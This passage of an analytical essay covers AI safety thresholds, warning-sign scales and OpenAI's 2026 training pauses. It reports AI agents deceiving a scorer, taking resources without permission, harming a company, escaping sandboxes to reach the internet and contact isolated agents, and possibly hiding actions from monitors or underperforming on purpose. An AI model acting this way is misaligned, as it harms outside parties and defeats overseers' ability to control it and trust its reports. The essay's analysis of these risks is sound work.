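Anthropic may already have passed its main research threshold. The company said in August that it had not, as Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. But after METR found that progress had doubled, Cotra wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. The policy's wording supports her view, because it requires Anthropic only to "observe or expect" a doubling and to find it plausible, as METR did, that automation explains much of it.

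Anthropic could still dispute this, because METR's margin of error includes values above and below a doubling. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to AI's abilities as a whole. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish promised an account of where the company stands, along with new safety measures. Even if Anthropic concedes this, its policy will not require it to stop training.

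OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold led to a similar dispute. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, several experts said the models responsible seemed to have met this definition, so OpenAI should have halted their development. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported this but that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for doubt. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed.

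OpenAI acted sooner on its next model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, describes Astra as the company's first model at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model, with limits on what most users could do.

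The threshold had an effect, because OpenAI tightened security on a suspicion, more than three weeks before it was sure. But although Critical had once sounded like a reason to halt, in practice OpenAI could continue if it met certain conditions. This may be reasonable if the safeguards are good enough, but outsiders have had little opportunity to check whether they are.

### When measurement falls behind

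Tests tend to become useless just as a model gets near the level they were written to detect. Until evaluators write harder ones, the model's developer has to rely on opinion, as Anthropic found.

Official reviews are slower still. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains that the report's leaders had to publish an update by October. Between January and August, the length of software task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. By August, a government that had last reviewed its rules in January would have been using a figure about a third of the current one.

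Another approach is to watch what AI systems do rather than what they can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list the signs they would expect to see before an attack, then record each one as it appears. The institute's seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

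| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the signs |
| 1 | Signs in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm |

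The July attack is hard to assign to one level. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agents deceived their scorer, took resources without permission and harmed an outside company, which suggests level 4. OpenAI contained the agents, so the attack was not level 5. The scheme also leaves the response to each level for later work, so two governments could agree that the world was at level 4 and still disagree about whether to act.

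### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence that warnings can work is that OpenAI interrupted its own research several times after July.

| When | What stopped | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | The service that ran software for training, and frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | OpenAI restarted workloads one by one under new controls |
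| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI restarted it after a period of smaller training runs and tests |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules | Each workload could resume after moving to a secure environment |
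| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and no internet access during training |

None of these stopped the company as a whole, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that the August pause did not cover all research, training or products. But the new monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% as much as the work it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Researchers also could not negotiate an end date. Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not proceed until their work met the requirements, "as long as it takes".

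OpenAI has ended its September pause, which began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped their enclosures, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents that should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed what they found. It said it had not discovered a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a more difficult route exists.

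*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

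OpenAI tightened its rules again on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) says that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide. Under the August rules, an alert could take 30 minutes to reach staff, who then had another 30 to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. In July, agents had found a way to work out every answer in their test within hours, so a one-hour response is useful but leaves little margin.

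These changes show that developers can stop and that incidents can change a company's behaviour within weeks, but not that developers would stop for long. The August and September pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the gap between the leading American companies at two months or less, so OpenAI could have paused without losing more than its likely lead. It would be harder for a company to stop if a danger took a year to fix.

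### Slowing alone or together

Anthropic said it dropped its pledge because a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

The argument is sound if rivals are close behind and more reckless. But every company can make it about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops, even when each would prefer that they all pause. It is also a poor excuse for a company far ahead of its rivals, which could wait without losing its lead.

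A joint slowdown would avoid the problem. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in an essay on 12 September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Huang and President Trump opposed it. By METR's account, Anthropic was meanwhile developing AI about twice as fast as before. Amodei can consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone, but this also means that his support for a slowdown has so far done little to slow Anthropic.

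The news site Arab48 reports that on 9 September OpenAI proposed mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and clear criteria for slowing or stopping development. OpenAI also said that fully autonomous self-improvement should not be a goal until people know it can be done safely.

NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wants governments to license the largest training runs, monitor large concentrations of computing power, send in independent auditors and require companies to report possible losses of control. Under his plan, smaller developers could still build practical products. Turner distrusts voluntary promises because he thinks they weaken under commercial and government pressure. He says he left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon deal that he believed broke the company's commitments.

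Under licensing, companies could no longer refuse to slow down on the grounds that a domestic rival might carry on. A foreign rival still could, which is why *AI 2040* depends on a deal with China. For now, the Trump administration encourages companies to regulate themselves, so nobody can force a company to slow down if it refuses.

Slowing AI development also has a drawback, because halting work on models that can find software flaws would leave such flaws open for longer. For example, the agents that tested OpenAI's defences found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software uses, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions. This is a good reason to keep using AI for defence, but a weaker reason to hurry towards the next generation, because present models can already find such flaws.

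### Whether AI can do the safety work

If people will not slow AI down enough, they could try to speed up alignment. OpenAI plans to use each generation of models to help make the next one safer. When it moved its research to more secure systems in August, it moved safety and alignment work first. In its account of its research, OpenAI also warns that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

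Alignment research would have to speed up more than the rest of AI research. In the earlier illustration of Russell's two transitions, researchers needed eight years to solve the control problem and had three. If AI doubles the pace of both alignment and capabilities research, they need four years and have a year and a half, so the solution still comes too late. Alignment research would have to go about 5.3 times as fast as before to finish within that year and a half.

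AI already helps with containment. OpenAI's agents found holes that its staff had missed, and AI systems monitor other models' actions for signs of theft or deception. A person can check much of this work. For example, if an agent claims to have reached the internet, a person can confirm whether it did.

Alignment research is harder to check, and the early signs are less encouraging. Models' designs for new AI tests were of no use to METR, and Mowshowitz noted in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A low score could mean that a model lacks the ability or that it is holding back. OpenAI's framework treats holding back as a risk that needs more study. Developers would give the model more training in the first case and trust it much less in the second.

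Anthropic warns in its recommendations that by the time AI can automate research, it may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety and be able to tamper with that evidence. Companies would then need very high standards of proof, and some of the proof would have to come from people or systems that the model being examined could not influence. Few companies will be able to supply such proof if their own researchers are out of practice by then.
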